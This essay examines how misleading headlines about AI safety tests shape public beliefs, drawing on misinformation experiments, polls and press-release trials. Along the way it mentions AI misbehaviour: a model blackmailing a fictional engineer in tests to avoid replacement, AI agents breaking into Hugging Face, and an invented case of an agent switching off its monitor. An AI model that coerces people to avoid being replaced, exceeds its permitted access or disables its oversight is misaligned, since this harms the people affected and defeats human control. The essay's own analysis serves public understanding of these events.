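Searching for more information can also mislead readers. In a second experiment, Aslett and colleagues encouraged some participants to search online before they judged an article. Searching made people 7.1 points more likely to believe true articles, but also 5.9 points more likely to believe false or misleading ones. The effect was at least as large among people whose politics the article contradicted, so looking for stories that suited their politics does not fully explain it.

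*Query Smarter, Trust Better?* (2025) suggests a reason. It reanalyzed the search data from this research and found that people who believed a false article had typed search terms very close to its headline. Searching for the exact wording tends to bring up other copies of the same claim. The finding is only a correlation, and people who already believed an article may have been less inventive in their searches. Still, someone who doubted that an AI model had gone rogue in the Hugging Face break-in and searched for "OpenAI model went rogue" in July 2026 would have found the same phrase at Reuters, DW and *Scientific American*, and might have taken the repetition for confirmation.

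### Doubt that wears off

Sensational wording can make people less likely to believe a headline. *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims* (Phillips, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared calm and emotional versions of the same false headlines, and people believed the emotional versions less. Because both versions made the same claim, the difference can be attributed to the wording. Many other comparisons don't separate the effect of wording from the effect of the claim, because the most emotional headlines often make the wildest claims.

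Exaggeration seems more dangerous when it is calmly worded. The headline "AI model disables its monitor" omits that this happened in a simulation. A version with "Terrifying" in front would omit it too, but readers would have more reason to distrust it.

*The Immediate and Delayed Beliefs in Headlines With High-arousal Sentence Starters* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Communication Research*, reports the experiments PsyPost describes, in which readers' early distrust of headlines with sensational openings faded. In the first of the five experiments, 503 people in China rated how much they believed various headlines. One group saw "Shocking! Smoking may bring lower back pain" and another saw the same sentence without "Shocking!". Participants believed the sensational version less. When they rated the claims again 54 days later, without the sensational openings, their belief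 in the claims that had originally begun with "Shocking!" or a similar word had risen.

The same pattern appeared in the second experiment after only two weeks. In the third, participants also read a short article under the headline, and belief still dropped at first and recovered later. Averaged over all five experiments, the drop and the recovery were both medium-sized, which is large compared with most effects in this field.

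The recovery shows that the early doubt wore off, not that people ended up believing a claim more strongly because it had once begun with "Shocking!". The researchers used only true claims to avoid planting false beliefs, so participants who lost their doubts became better informed. A false claim might recover in the same way, but the study didn't test this. Zhou and colleagues also caution that results might differ for other kinds of news and for readers outside China.

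A sleeper effect is a delayed rise in belief in a message that came with a reason for doubt. Psychologists have argued about it for decades because it often fails to appear. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) reports 16 experiments on when it does. The effect appeared reliably when people noted the important arguments in a message and got the reason for doubt afterwards. In the Chinese headlines, the reason for doubt came first. The new results may mean that the effect occurs under more conditions than Pratkanis and colleagues thought, or that something else caused the recovery in belief.

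### Why a first impression can last

Researchers have proposed several explanations for the lasting influence of a headline, and the evidence for them varies a good deal.

One explanation is that the headline tells readers what the article is about, so they pay more attention to the parts that fit. Someone who has just read "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed" will look for the blackmail and may skim the sentence about the model's preference for ethical methods. This explanation fits the burglary result, in which students remembered the trend in the headline better than the other one. But the students had also seen that trend twice, in the headline and in the text, and repetition improves memory, so the quiz scores alone can't show whether the headline changed how they read.

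Another explanation is that readers form an impression from the headline and then fail to revise it, even when they read and understand the correction. Ecker and colleagues found some evidence for this in their second experiment, in which 47 students read crime stories with a photograph of someone involved. Sometimes the headline was about someone other than the person pictured, though the text and caption made clear who was who. Students still rated a victim's face more negatively if the headline had been about the criminal, and a criminal's face more positively if it had been about the victim.

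The best test of readers' failure to revise their beliefs comes from research on news stories that are later corrected. *The continued influence of implied and explicitly stated misinformation in news reports* (2015) compared stories that stated a false cause for an event with stories that only hinted at one. Corrections helped in both cases, but much less after a hint, even when the correction included another explanation of the event. A further experiment ruled out disbelief in the correction as the reason.

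This is worrying for AI coverage because misleading AI headlines mostly imply false claims rather than state them. The headline "Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced" doesn't state that the engineer was a real person, but readers infer it, and a sentence in the article explaining that the scenario was fictional may not fully correct that inference. The experiments were about the causes of events, so applying them to headlines is an extrapolation.

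The evidence so far is against the idea that people learn less from an article with a clickbait headline because they think less about it. Carcioppolo and colleagues gave participants 20 empty boxes and asked them to list every thought they had about what they had read, one per box. The number of thoughts did not depend on the headline, and people who listed more thoughts did not score higher. The researchers counted the thoughts without checking whether each one expressed agreement or disagreement with the article, so a better measure might show an effect.

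In their fourth experiment, Zhou and colleagues tested whether early doubt faded only because people forgot why they had distrusted a claim. Before the second rating, they reminded some participants by showing them the original headline again, including the word "Shocking!" Belief still grew, with or without the reminder. The researchers think people had stopped associating the claim with the sensational wording that first made them doubt it, so seeing the two together again no longer had the same effect. They also acknowledge that sensational words might make a claim easier to remember.

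Repetition could also matter, since everyone in these experiments encountered each claim at least twice. *You won't believe it! Truth judgments for clickbait headlines* found that people are more likely to believe clickbait headlines they have seen before, but that repetition increases belief in ordinary headlines more. Repetition alone would therefore not make clickbait headlines as believable as ordinary ones.

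### Null results and untested stories

Several experiments have looked for effects of headlines and found none. Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020), in *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, randomly assigned people to read clickbait or traditional headlines. The type of headline made no measurable difference to how much information people retained, how much they trusted the media or how hostile they felt toward the other political side.

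The null result also has problems, which Munger described in a talk summary. One group of participants came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. He called that sample "essentially useless" for the purpose, because nobody in it was really inexperienced with the internet. The other group came from Facebook advertisements and did include such people, but most of those who started the survey found it too difficult to finish. The larger study by Carcioppolo and colleagues also recruited from Mechanical Turk, so the first objection applies to it too. If inexperienced readers are easier to mislead, that study may have underestimated the harm.

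In a test that closely resembled the Australian one, 138 college students read three articles under accurate or misleading headlines. The headline had no effect on memory, and it affected the students' conclusions only for the article on stem cell research. With 51 students in the Australian experiment and 138 in this one, neither is large enough to settle the question. The difference between 46 and 58 percent is probably best treated as an upper estimate until someone repeats the experiment with many more people.

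The form of a headline also seems to matter less when the article is short and clear. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, 217 people read fact-checking articles whose headlines either asked whether a rumor was true or denied it. They remembered the main point and the details equally well with either kind of headline, perhaps because neither kind was misleading.

Laboratory experiments may understate the harm headlines do, because participants in the full-article groups had the whole text in front of them and knew that questions might follow. At home, people often stop reading partway through. Big Think recalls a British story about a diet that supposedly cut the risk of breast cancer by 40 percent, in which readers had to reach paragraph 19 to learn that the study had not measured breast cancer at all. The BBC's blackmail article mentioned the fictional company in its ninth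 paragraph. A reader who stops after the fourth paragraph won't learn much of what the headline left out.

Researchers also know little about what happens after an experiment ends. *What do we study when we study misinformation?* (2023) reviewed 555 papers and found that most dealt with the short-term effects of brief texts, usually on belief. Few measured whether people behaved differently afterwards. The Chinese study is unusual for its 54-day gap, but its participants only rated statements.

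None of these experiments used a story about AI, and few experiments have tested headlines about AI risk. Headlines could mislead readers more easily about AI than about health, because most people have no experience to check them against. Readers know from their own lives that smoking is bad for the lungs, which gives them some protection against a headline that blames air pollution for most lung cancer. Hardly anyone knows how an AI company tests its models, or that the company in the story might be fictional.

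The missing experiment would not be difficult to run. Researchers could take a real article about the blackmail test and give it either its original headline or one that begins "In a fictional scenario". Some participants would see only the headline, some the first four paragraphs and some the whole text. To start with, researchers would only need to ask whether a real engineer received a threat and whether the model had behaved this way in ordinary use. They should count "I do not know" answers separately and ask everyone again a few weeks later.

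## What AI headlines do to public beliefs about risk

A misleading headline can give readers a false idea of one story. Hundreds of them over several years could change what people believe about AI in general. They could make people more afraid than the evidence justifies, or so used to warnings that they ignore a justified one.

To tell whether either has happened, we need a standard for accurate beliefs, such as calibration, which is the match between how confident people are in claims and how often those claims prove true. Someone who is 90 percent sure of each of 20 statements about AI is well calibrated if 18 of them are true and overconfident if only 12 are.

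Newspaper readers' estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are hard to check for calibration because nobody knows the right answer. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) cites a survey in which the median machine-learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI could lead to an outcome such as extinction. Evan Hubinger's estimate was more than 10 percent, and some researchers put it close to zero. Reading more about the subject doesn't seem to settle the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that AI experts given articles on AI safety became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance.

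Many other beliefs about AI risk can be checked against known facts. Claude never blackmailed a real engineer, but OpenAI's agents did break into a real company. Anthropic also published how often Claude attempted blackmail in its tests. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the engineer was real is badly calibrated on that point, whatever the true risk of extinction is. Headlines are especially likely to distort these beliefs because they often leave out whether something happened in a test and how often it happened.

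### How much an overused headline tells a reader

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which evidence should change a belief. The change should be large if we would see the evidence much more often when the belief is true than when it is false, and small if we would see it almost as often either way.

Suppose one alarming AI story in ten concerns misbehavior in ordinary use, and the others concern tests. Editors put the headline "AI goes rogue" on 80 percent of the stories about ordinary use and on 60 percent of the rest. These numbers are invented. Before seeing the headline, a reader should think there is a 10 percent chance that a given story is about ordinary use. After seeing it, the chance is

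P(ordinary use | headline) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.62 ≈ 13%

By the same calculation, 1,000 alarming stories would include 100 about ordinary use and 900 about tests. The headline would appear on 80 of the stories about ordinary use and 540 of those about tests, so only 80 of the 620 stories with the headline would be about ordinary use.

The result depends heavily on how often editors use the headline for tests.

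| Stories about tests that have the headline | All stories with the headline, out of 1,000 | Chance that a story with the headline is about ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 | 47% |
| 30% | 350 | 23% |
| 60% | 620 | 13% |
| 80% | 800 | 10% |

The headline in the last row is equally common on both kinds of story, so readers can't use it to work out which kind they are reading.

A reader might believe that editors use "AI goes rogue" mostly for real incidents and put it on only 10 percent of stories about tests. That reader would think a story with that headline has a 47 percent chance of being about ordinary use, when the true figure is 13 percent. The reader is reasoning correctly from a wrong belief about how editors use the phrase. They could correct that belief only by opening many articles and keeping count, which hardly anyone does.

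Repetition makes the error worse. If the same reader sees the phrase at three outlets and treats each as separate evidence, they will be 98 percent sure that the misbehavior happened in ordinary use. But if all three outlets took the phrase from one news agency, the second and third add no evidence, and the chance is still 13 percent.

Readers can also make the opposite mistake. Someone who has learned that editors overuse the phrase will give it little weight even at an outlet that uses it carefully, and will put the chance that the story is about a real incident at 13 percent when it should be 47 percent. Readers' assumptions can also become outdated. If AI systems begin to misbehave more in ordinary use, so that three alarming stories in ten are about real incidents, a reader should estimate 36 percent even when the headline overuses the phrase. A reader who still assumes one in ten will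 stay at 13 percent.

Real readers don't calculate like this, and nobody seems to have counted how often editors use "rogue" for tests and how often for real incidents. The example only shows why a dramatic phrase can provide almost no evidence. Adding "in tests" to the headline would tell readers that it doesn't describe a real incident.

### Experiments with headlines about catastrophe

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how AI headlines affect people's beliefs about AI. They wanted to check whether coverage of existential risk distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation, as critics often argue. Existential risk here means the danger that AI might destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future.

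Three online experiments in 2024 had 10,800 participants in total. The experiments in February and June had 3,000 and 4,800 American participants, and the one in May had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons. In each experiment, one group saw five headlines about existential risks, each with a short lead text. Other groups saw five headlines about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that style would not affect the results.

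Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. The table shows how the ratings changed among people who had seen the headlines about existential risk, compared with the control group. The last column gives the p-value corrected for the number of tests, which researchers usually want below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so without the correction, about three would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance even if all 69 were false.

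| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
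| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines about catastrophe raised the rating for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, as if one participant in four had chosen the next higher number. On the ten-point scale, which has more than twice the range, the increase was hardly larger and could have been due to chance.

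Reading about existential risk did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. In May, people who had read about it rated the impact of immediate harms somewhat lower, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance and did not recur in June. Their other ratings of immediate harms stayed the same or rose slightly. This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not crowd out people's other worries. It is weaker evidence about legislators and charities, who have limited time and money and may have to choose between problems.

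The study's most consistent result comes from its weakest part, the capability question. Participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. After reading the headlines, someone might reasonably decide that AI could cause a catastrophe but almost certainly won't. Hoes and Gilardi noticed after the first experiment that the question might mix likelihood and impact, so they added separate questions about each. Their paper charts the rated likelihood of catastrophe for each group, but its text gives no estimate of how much the headlines changed it.

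Participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms and of benefits. This is also puzzling, because a catastrophe for all humanity would be worse than job losses by almost any standard. Some people may have used the scale to express how seriously they took the subject.

The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, presented these ratings as evidence of alarm. Participants rated immediate harms as more likely than apocalyptic ones, and AI as more capable of causing them. But none of the three main ratings measured alarm, and people can be more alarmed by an unlikely disaster than by a probable nuisance. The interpretation was already in the paper's abstract, which describes respondents as "much more concerned" with immediate risks.

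The study has some important gaps as evidence about headlines. None of the participants read a full article, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of an exaggerated headline from that of an accurate one on the same subject. Participants gave their ratings in the same session, with no later follow-up. They also saw five headlines on one theme in a row, which few people would in an ordinary news feed, and this may have made the effect larger than a single headline's would be. However, people who follow the news see far more than five AI headlines in a year.

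Another experiment suggests that the subject of a text affects people's views of AI more than whether its wording makes AI sound human. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) found that anthropomorphic language had a negligible immediate effect on those views, while texts explicitly about risk did change them. If this holds for headlines, "AI plotted to hide its mistakes" may change people's general views less than critics of such language fear, though it could still give them a false belief about the particular model.

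People can change their minds much more after hearing a longer argument. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk and discussion at Harvard, where the audience estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe if AI development continued unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent during the event. But the audience had chosen to attend, and there was no control group. Their median before the talk was already ten times the 5 percent from the survey of researchers, although the two surveys asked different questions.

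Alarm may also affect how much people support AI-related policies. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes an experiment in which people became more supportive of these policies after reading about AI as technological progress and less supportive after reading about its risks. Another study in the review found that following AI news could produce trust and fear at the same time.

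### Small effects on large audiences

A shift of a quarter of a point on a survey scale is small, but a popular headline can reach tens of millions of people. Its total effect depends on how much it changes the beliefs of the average person who sees it and how many people see it. Suppose 50,000 people see a hoax website's headline claiming that an AI has killed someone, and 2 percent of them believe it. Another 20 million see a newspaper's misleading headline about a real safety test, and only 0.1 percent are convinced. The newspaper headline still convinces 20,000 people, compared with 1,000 for the hoax.

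Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand used this approach in a 2024 study of COVID-19 vaccine headlines on Facebook, which MIT Sloan describes in *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). The researchers showed people headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and measured how each one changed their intention to get vaccinated. Other people rated the same headlines on qualities such as plausibility. The best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested the vaccine was bad for people's health.

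The researchers then used ratings and software to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook during the first three months of the vaccine rollout, and multiplied each prediction by the link's number of views. According to the abstract of Allen (2025), *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook*, the experiments had 18,725 participants, and the estimates covered about 233 million American users.

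Vaccine posts that Facebook's fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation were the most persuasive per view, but they received only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views, or about 8 million. Vaccine-skeptical posts without a flag were less persuasive, but far more people saw them. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that unflagged posts lowered the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 points for flagged posts, a 46-fold difference.

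The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after receiving the vaccine. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged posts combined. The article said that the cause of death was uncertain, but the headline suggested that the vaccine was to blame. A fact-checker could hardly have called the headline false, because the doctor did die after receiving the vaccine.

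The 46-fold figure is less certain than it sounds because it relies on predictions for about 13,000 links that the researchers did not test, and it concerns people's intentions rather than their behavior. MIT Sloan also reports that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if they had not seen the vaccine-skeptical posts, but this estimate comes from an exploratory analysis. In its headline, MIT Sloan attributes the harm to mainstream sources, but the 46-fold figure covers unflagged vaccine-skeptical posts from all sources.

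Other research has found smaller effects or none. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, false headlines about COVID-19 vaccines did not lower people's intention to get vaccinated in any of three studies. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, describes the average effect of misinformation on intentions as small. A small average effect is compatible with Allen's results, because her large total comes from the number of views, but no number of views would produce that total if the effect were zero.

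The three null results may have occurred, the researchers suggest, because most participants had already made up their minds about the vaccines, and changing an opinion is harder than forming one. If so, headlines about AI safety tests might influence readers more than vaccine headlines do, because few people have a firm opinion about how a language model behaves when someone threatens to replace it.

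Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for AI headlines, but the method suggests starting with the blackmail and "rogue" headlines from the BBC, Reuters and *Fortune*. Although they were mild compared with a hoax about killer robots, they probably reached more people and so are more likely to have had the kind of influence that Allen and her colleagues describe.

### What surveys have found

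The longest series of polls on extinction from AI, by the polling company YouGov, does not show the steady rise in fear that should appear if years of alarming headlines had steadily frightened the public. YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 percent in a November poll of 1,989 adults (YouGov, 2023), and by the end of 2024 it had fallen to 36 percent in a smaller sample of 1,110 reported by MarketingProfs.

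Concern therefore fell while AI was becoming a regular subject of news. It later recovered somewhat, with YouGov reporting in 2025 that concern had risen since March of that year. In March 2026, 41 percent told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. The question did not mention AI, so people may also have been thinking of nuclear weapons or engineered viruses.

A commenter in *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an online forum discussion, points out that "How concerned are you?" is also an ambiguous question. People's level of concern may not match how likely they think extinction is. Someone who thinks it has a 1 percent chance might be very concerned, because 1 percent is a lot for an event that would kill everyone. Someone who thinks it is likely but impossible to prevent might have stopped worrying.

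Other pollsters have asked about likelihood directly. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27 percent thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Jain (2026) reported this under the headline *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. The headline slightly misstates both findings. These voters considered extinction likely, which is stronger than "could", and ranking at least two other issues above AI does not mean they didn't care about it.

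More people worry about the speed of AI development than about extinction. For the latest large poll, AP-NORC, a joint research center of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between September 24 and 28, 2026, about two weeks after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The margin of error for the full sample was 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. About eight in ten considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

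It is tempting to compare this with polls from before the Hugging Face break-in and the extinction forecasts.

| Poll (2026) | Too fast | About right | Too slow | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February | 63% | 19% | 2% | 16% |
| AP-NORC, September | 64% | 27% | 8% | not reported |

The February figures come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Concern appears unchanged after seven months of dramatic news only if we count the people who were not sure, who made up a sixth of Pew's sample. Among those who gave an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, so concern might have fallen by September. YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May. These differences between pollsters are larger than any change we could reasonably attribute to the news.

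Our World in Data notes that comparable long-term opinion data on AI is rare. One of the better short series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asked the same question in June 2025 and June 2026. The share of adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life went from 50 to 52 percent, which could easily be sampling error. The second poll also ended before the July break-in.

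Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025 and found that 64 percent feared people would lose their jobs to AI, the most common fear in every state. The next most common fear, at 56 percent, was that people would become mentally dependent on AI. These results agree with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people take immediate harms more seriously than existential ones, even just after reading about existential risks.

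### What the public and Anthropic's staff expect

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey Anthropic published in October 2026, comes closer to testing calibration, although it concerns AI's abilities and effects on work, not its dangers. It found that 39 percent of American adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 percent of Anthropic's own staff.

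*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the research, describes an August survey of 10,980 adults and 1,334 Anthropic employees. The two groups had similar views on what AI could already do and disagreed mainly about the future. Workers among the public expected AI to be able to do an average of 28 percent of their own work by 2030, while Anthropic's staff expected 75 percent.

The agreement about what AI can do now is mildly reassuring. Anthropic's employees use the technology every day, so the two groups should have disagreed if headlines had left the public with wildly exaggerated ideas of it. But the survey doesn't show whether people know how AI models behave in safety tests. Someone who correctly believes that AI writes good emails could still wrongly believe that it blackmailed someone.

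The 39 percent also excludes people who said they did not know. Depending on the question, they made up between 12 and 21 percent of respondents, so the share of all adults who expect a Nobel-level discovery was probably between 31 and 34 percent. The staff could skip questions but could not answer that they did not know. Some of the gap may therefore reflect the public's uncertainty, which is compatible with good calibration.

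When the researchers repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in the second half of September, the share had risen from 39 to 44 percent, the largest change on any question. Coxon's resignation and the extinction forecasts came between the two surveys, but so did a lot of other AI news, and the survey cannot separate their effects. Unlike the extinction forecasts, this expectation can be checked by a specific date.

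### Too much alarm, or too little

Some experimental evidence supports the view that headlines inflate public alarm about AI. Headlines about catastrophe make people rate AI as more dangerous, at least for a few minutes, and the vaccine research suggests that small effects can add up across a large audience. The 27 percent of voters who considered extinction likely also seem far more pessimistic than the median researcher in the survey that Hoes and Gilardi cite. But concern about extinction was lower at the end of 2024 than in early 2023, which is hard to explain if headlines were steadily frightening people.

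A headline that alarms readers can make their beliefs more or less accurate. For a reader who is sure that AI agents never attack anyone outside a test, a headline about the Hugging Face break-in would be frightening and would correct a mistake. A headline about the fictional blackmail might frighten the same reader just as much, but it would leave them with a new false belief. A survey that measures only concern would record the same change in both cases.

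The opposite fear is that people will stop responding to warnings. A reader who learned in 2025 that the blackmailed engineer was fictional had some reason in July 2026 to assume, wrongly, that the hacking of Hugging Face was another simulation. The Bayes example shows how a sensible person could make that mistake, but it isn't evidence that many people did.

The evidence that people have stopped listening is indirect. The fall in YouGov's figures after 2023 fits that explanation, but people may instead have become less nervous about chatbots after using them. Voters who consider extinction likely but rank other issues higher may be numb to warnings, or they may be more worried about rent and medical bills. At the Harvard event, people who already knew more about the subject changed their estimates less, perhaps only because they had already taken the arguments into account.

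However, alarming headlines may not put readers off for long. In the Chinese experiments with headlines that began "Shocking!", people's distrust of the wording faded within weeks. Coxon's resignation post also drew more than 100 million views after three years of alarming AI headlines. Views measure attention rather than belief, but people who had stopped listening to AI warnings would probably have scrolled past.

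So far, there is better evidence that headlines raise alarm than that they dull it, mainly because researchers have tested only the first effect. Testing the second would mean showing people exaggerated warnings for several weeks and then a real one, which takes longer and costs more than a single online session. Both effects could also occur at once in different readers. People who rarely follow AI news may take the word "rogue" too seriously because they have had little chance to learn how loosely editors use it, while people who read about AI every day may have learned to ignore it.

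## What researchers and editors can do about it

Researchers rarely choose the headline, but they write or approve much of the text it is based on. Exaggerated news tends to follow exaggerated press releases, so more careful releases are an obvious remedy. Researchers have tested this remedy in health news, but apparently not in AI news.

### A trial with 312 press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomized trial run with nine British press offices at universities, journals and research funders. The researchers received 312 health releases from the offices just before publication and randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

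For the first group, the researchers suggested wording that matched the evidence, such as "may" or "linked to" for observational studies and direct causal language for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could establish a cause. The third group got both kinds of suggestion, and the control group got only a synonym, such as "drink" for "beverage". Press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion.

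Coders who didn't know which group a release belonged to then examined 2,257 news stories. The table compares the stories first by what the researchers had planned to suggest, then by what the published release contained.

| Feature of the news story | Suggestion assigned | Not assigned | Release had the feature | Release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
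| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
| Statement about cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

By assignment, only the four-point difference in headlines was statistically significant. By content, all three differences were large.

The two comparisons differ because the groups ended up with similar releases. Many drafts were already careful, and the press offices accepted only 41 percent of the suggested changes to headlines and 60 percent of those to main claims. In the groups that received wording suggestions, 76 percent of the published releases had headlines that matched the evidence, compared with 70 percent in the other groups.

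A six-point difference between releases can't have much effect on the news. Suppose that the release fully explains why 60 percent of news headlines matched the evidence in one case and 32 percent in the other. The expected shares for the two sets of groups would then be

0.76 × 60 + 0.24 × 32 ≈ 53%

0.70 × 60 + 0.30 × 32 ≈ 52%

Even if careful wording had a strong effect, the trial would have found a difference of only about two points. But the comparison by content doesn't prove the effect is strong, because it ignores the random assignment. Press offices that write careful headlines may also publicize studies that are harder to exaggerate.

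Headlines improved only in the group that received both kinds of suggestion, where 62 percent matched the evidence. The figure was 52 percent in the control group and 49 percent in the group that received only the wording suggestions. The trial was not designed to test combinations, but this result suggests that a release should word its claim carefully and explain why.

Cautiously worded press releases did not clearly get less coverage. Fifty-five percent of releases led to at least one news story, whether or not the researchers had planned to suggest more careful wording. When releases were grouped by what they actually said, the figures were 58 and 60 percent. A drop of about nine percentage points is still within the margin of error.

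### Caveats and coverage

Earlier observational research also found no general loss of coverage when press releases included caveats. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) combined 534 releases from journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature* with 462 university releases from the team's previous study. Releases with a caveat about cause received news coverage 63 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for those without one. For caveats about advice, the figures were 48 percent with and 56 percent without, but only 29 releases had such a caveat, so that difference could easily be chance.

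Reporters also used the caveats in press releases. When releases included a caveat about cause, 46 percent of the stories based on them did too, compared with 10 percent of stories based on other releases. When releases justified their causal statements, 48 percent of the stories also gave a justification, compared with about 4 percent otherwise.

Sumner and colleagues warn that caveats may have worked because they were rare, and that reporters might ignore them if every release had one. In the later trial, where caveats were more common, only 20 percent of stories repeated them, though the two studies defined caveats differently.

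Press offices may also have changed their habits after researchers drew attention to the problem. In December 2014, Sumner and colleagues published their first study of exaggeration in press releases. In *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (2020), Bratton, Adams and colleagues compared releases from the first half of 2014 with those from the first half of 2015 and found that the share overstating a causal claim fell from 28 to 13 percent.

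Overstatement in the news fell from 30 to 20 percent. The drop was not statistically significant, but it was close to what Bratton and colleagues would have expected if the releases had influenced the news. The study included only 98 releases, and the rate in 2011 had been 19 percent, so 2014 may have been an unusually bad year.

### Testing more accurate headlines

Rony's University of Maryland dissertation, *When News Headlines Go Wrong* (2025), tested corrected headlines on 399 people in the US. The nine original headlines were misleading and mostly about health, science and technology. Rony corrected three by adding context, three by removing emotive words and three by adding uncertainty. For example, "Sleeping with the light on may be harmful to you" became a warning about "moderate light".

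Each participant saw three headlines, either all misleading or all corrected in the same way. For each headline, they answered one scored question about its meaning and rated its credibility. Credibility scores are relative, with an average of zero.

| Correction | Correct answers out of 3, misleading | Correct answers out of 3, corrected | Credibility, misleading | Credibility, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
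| Context added | 0.88 | 1.97 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Emotive words removed | 0.81 | 1.82 | −1.17 | 0.28 |
| Uncertainty added | 0.78 | 2.03 | 0.13 | 0.43 |

All three corrections improved understanding, but only removing emotive words clearly improved credibility. None measurably changed people's interest in reading or sharing the articles.

The measured gains in understanding are probably too large, because at least some of the questions were about information that a correction had added. Rony had also tested the headlines on 20 people and reworded three pairs in which the correction had not helped enough. The emotive headlines were also extreme. One began "Big Pharma Now Coming For Your Babies", so it is unsurprising that people found the corrected version more credible.

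The result on interest is the one most likely to persuade editors, but it is weaker than it looks. Rony measured interest by asking people to choose one of four headlines to click on. All four were in the same style, so a lurid headline competed only with other lurid headlines. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a careful headline would lose to a lurid one, which is what an editor needs to know. With about 65 people in each group, it also couldn't have detected an advantage as small as the one negative words had in Upworthy's tests.

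Good evidence still supports the basic advice to include the missing condition. In Li and colleagues' research on misleading previews, adding a few words fixed most of the headlines.

### One finding, written twice

The next example applies this to alignment research, using the earlier invented finding that an AI model switched off its monitoring software in 12 of 200 runs of a simulated office job.

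| Part | Conditions that an editor can cut | Conditions that are hard to cut |
|---|---|---|
| Title | AI agents can disable their monitors | Twelve of 200 simulated jobs ended with an AI agent disabling its monitor |
| First sentence | An AI agent with an office job switched off the software that was monitoring it. | Twelve of 200 simulated office jobs ended with an AI agent switching off the software that was monitoring it. |
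| Summary | AI agents increasingly work without supervision. We found that an agent can switch off its monitor. We used a simulated office. The behavior occurred in 12 of 200 runs. | Twelve of 200 simulated office jobs ended with an AI agent switching off its monitor, and the other 188 ended with the monitor still running. All 200 simulations used the same model, so they don't show how often agents do this in real use. |

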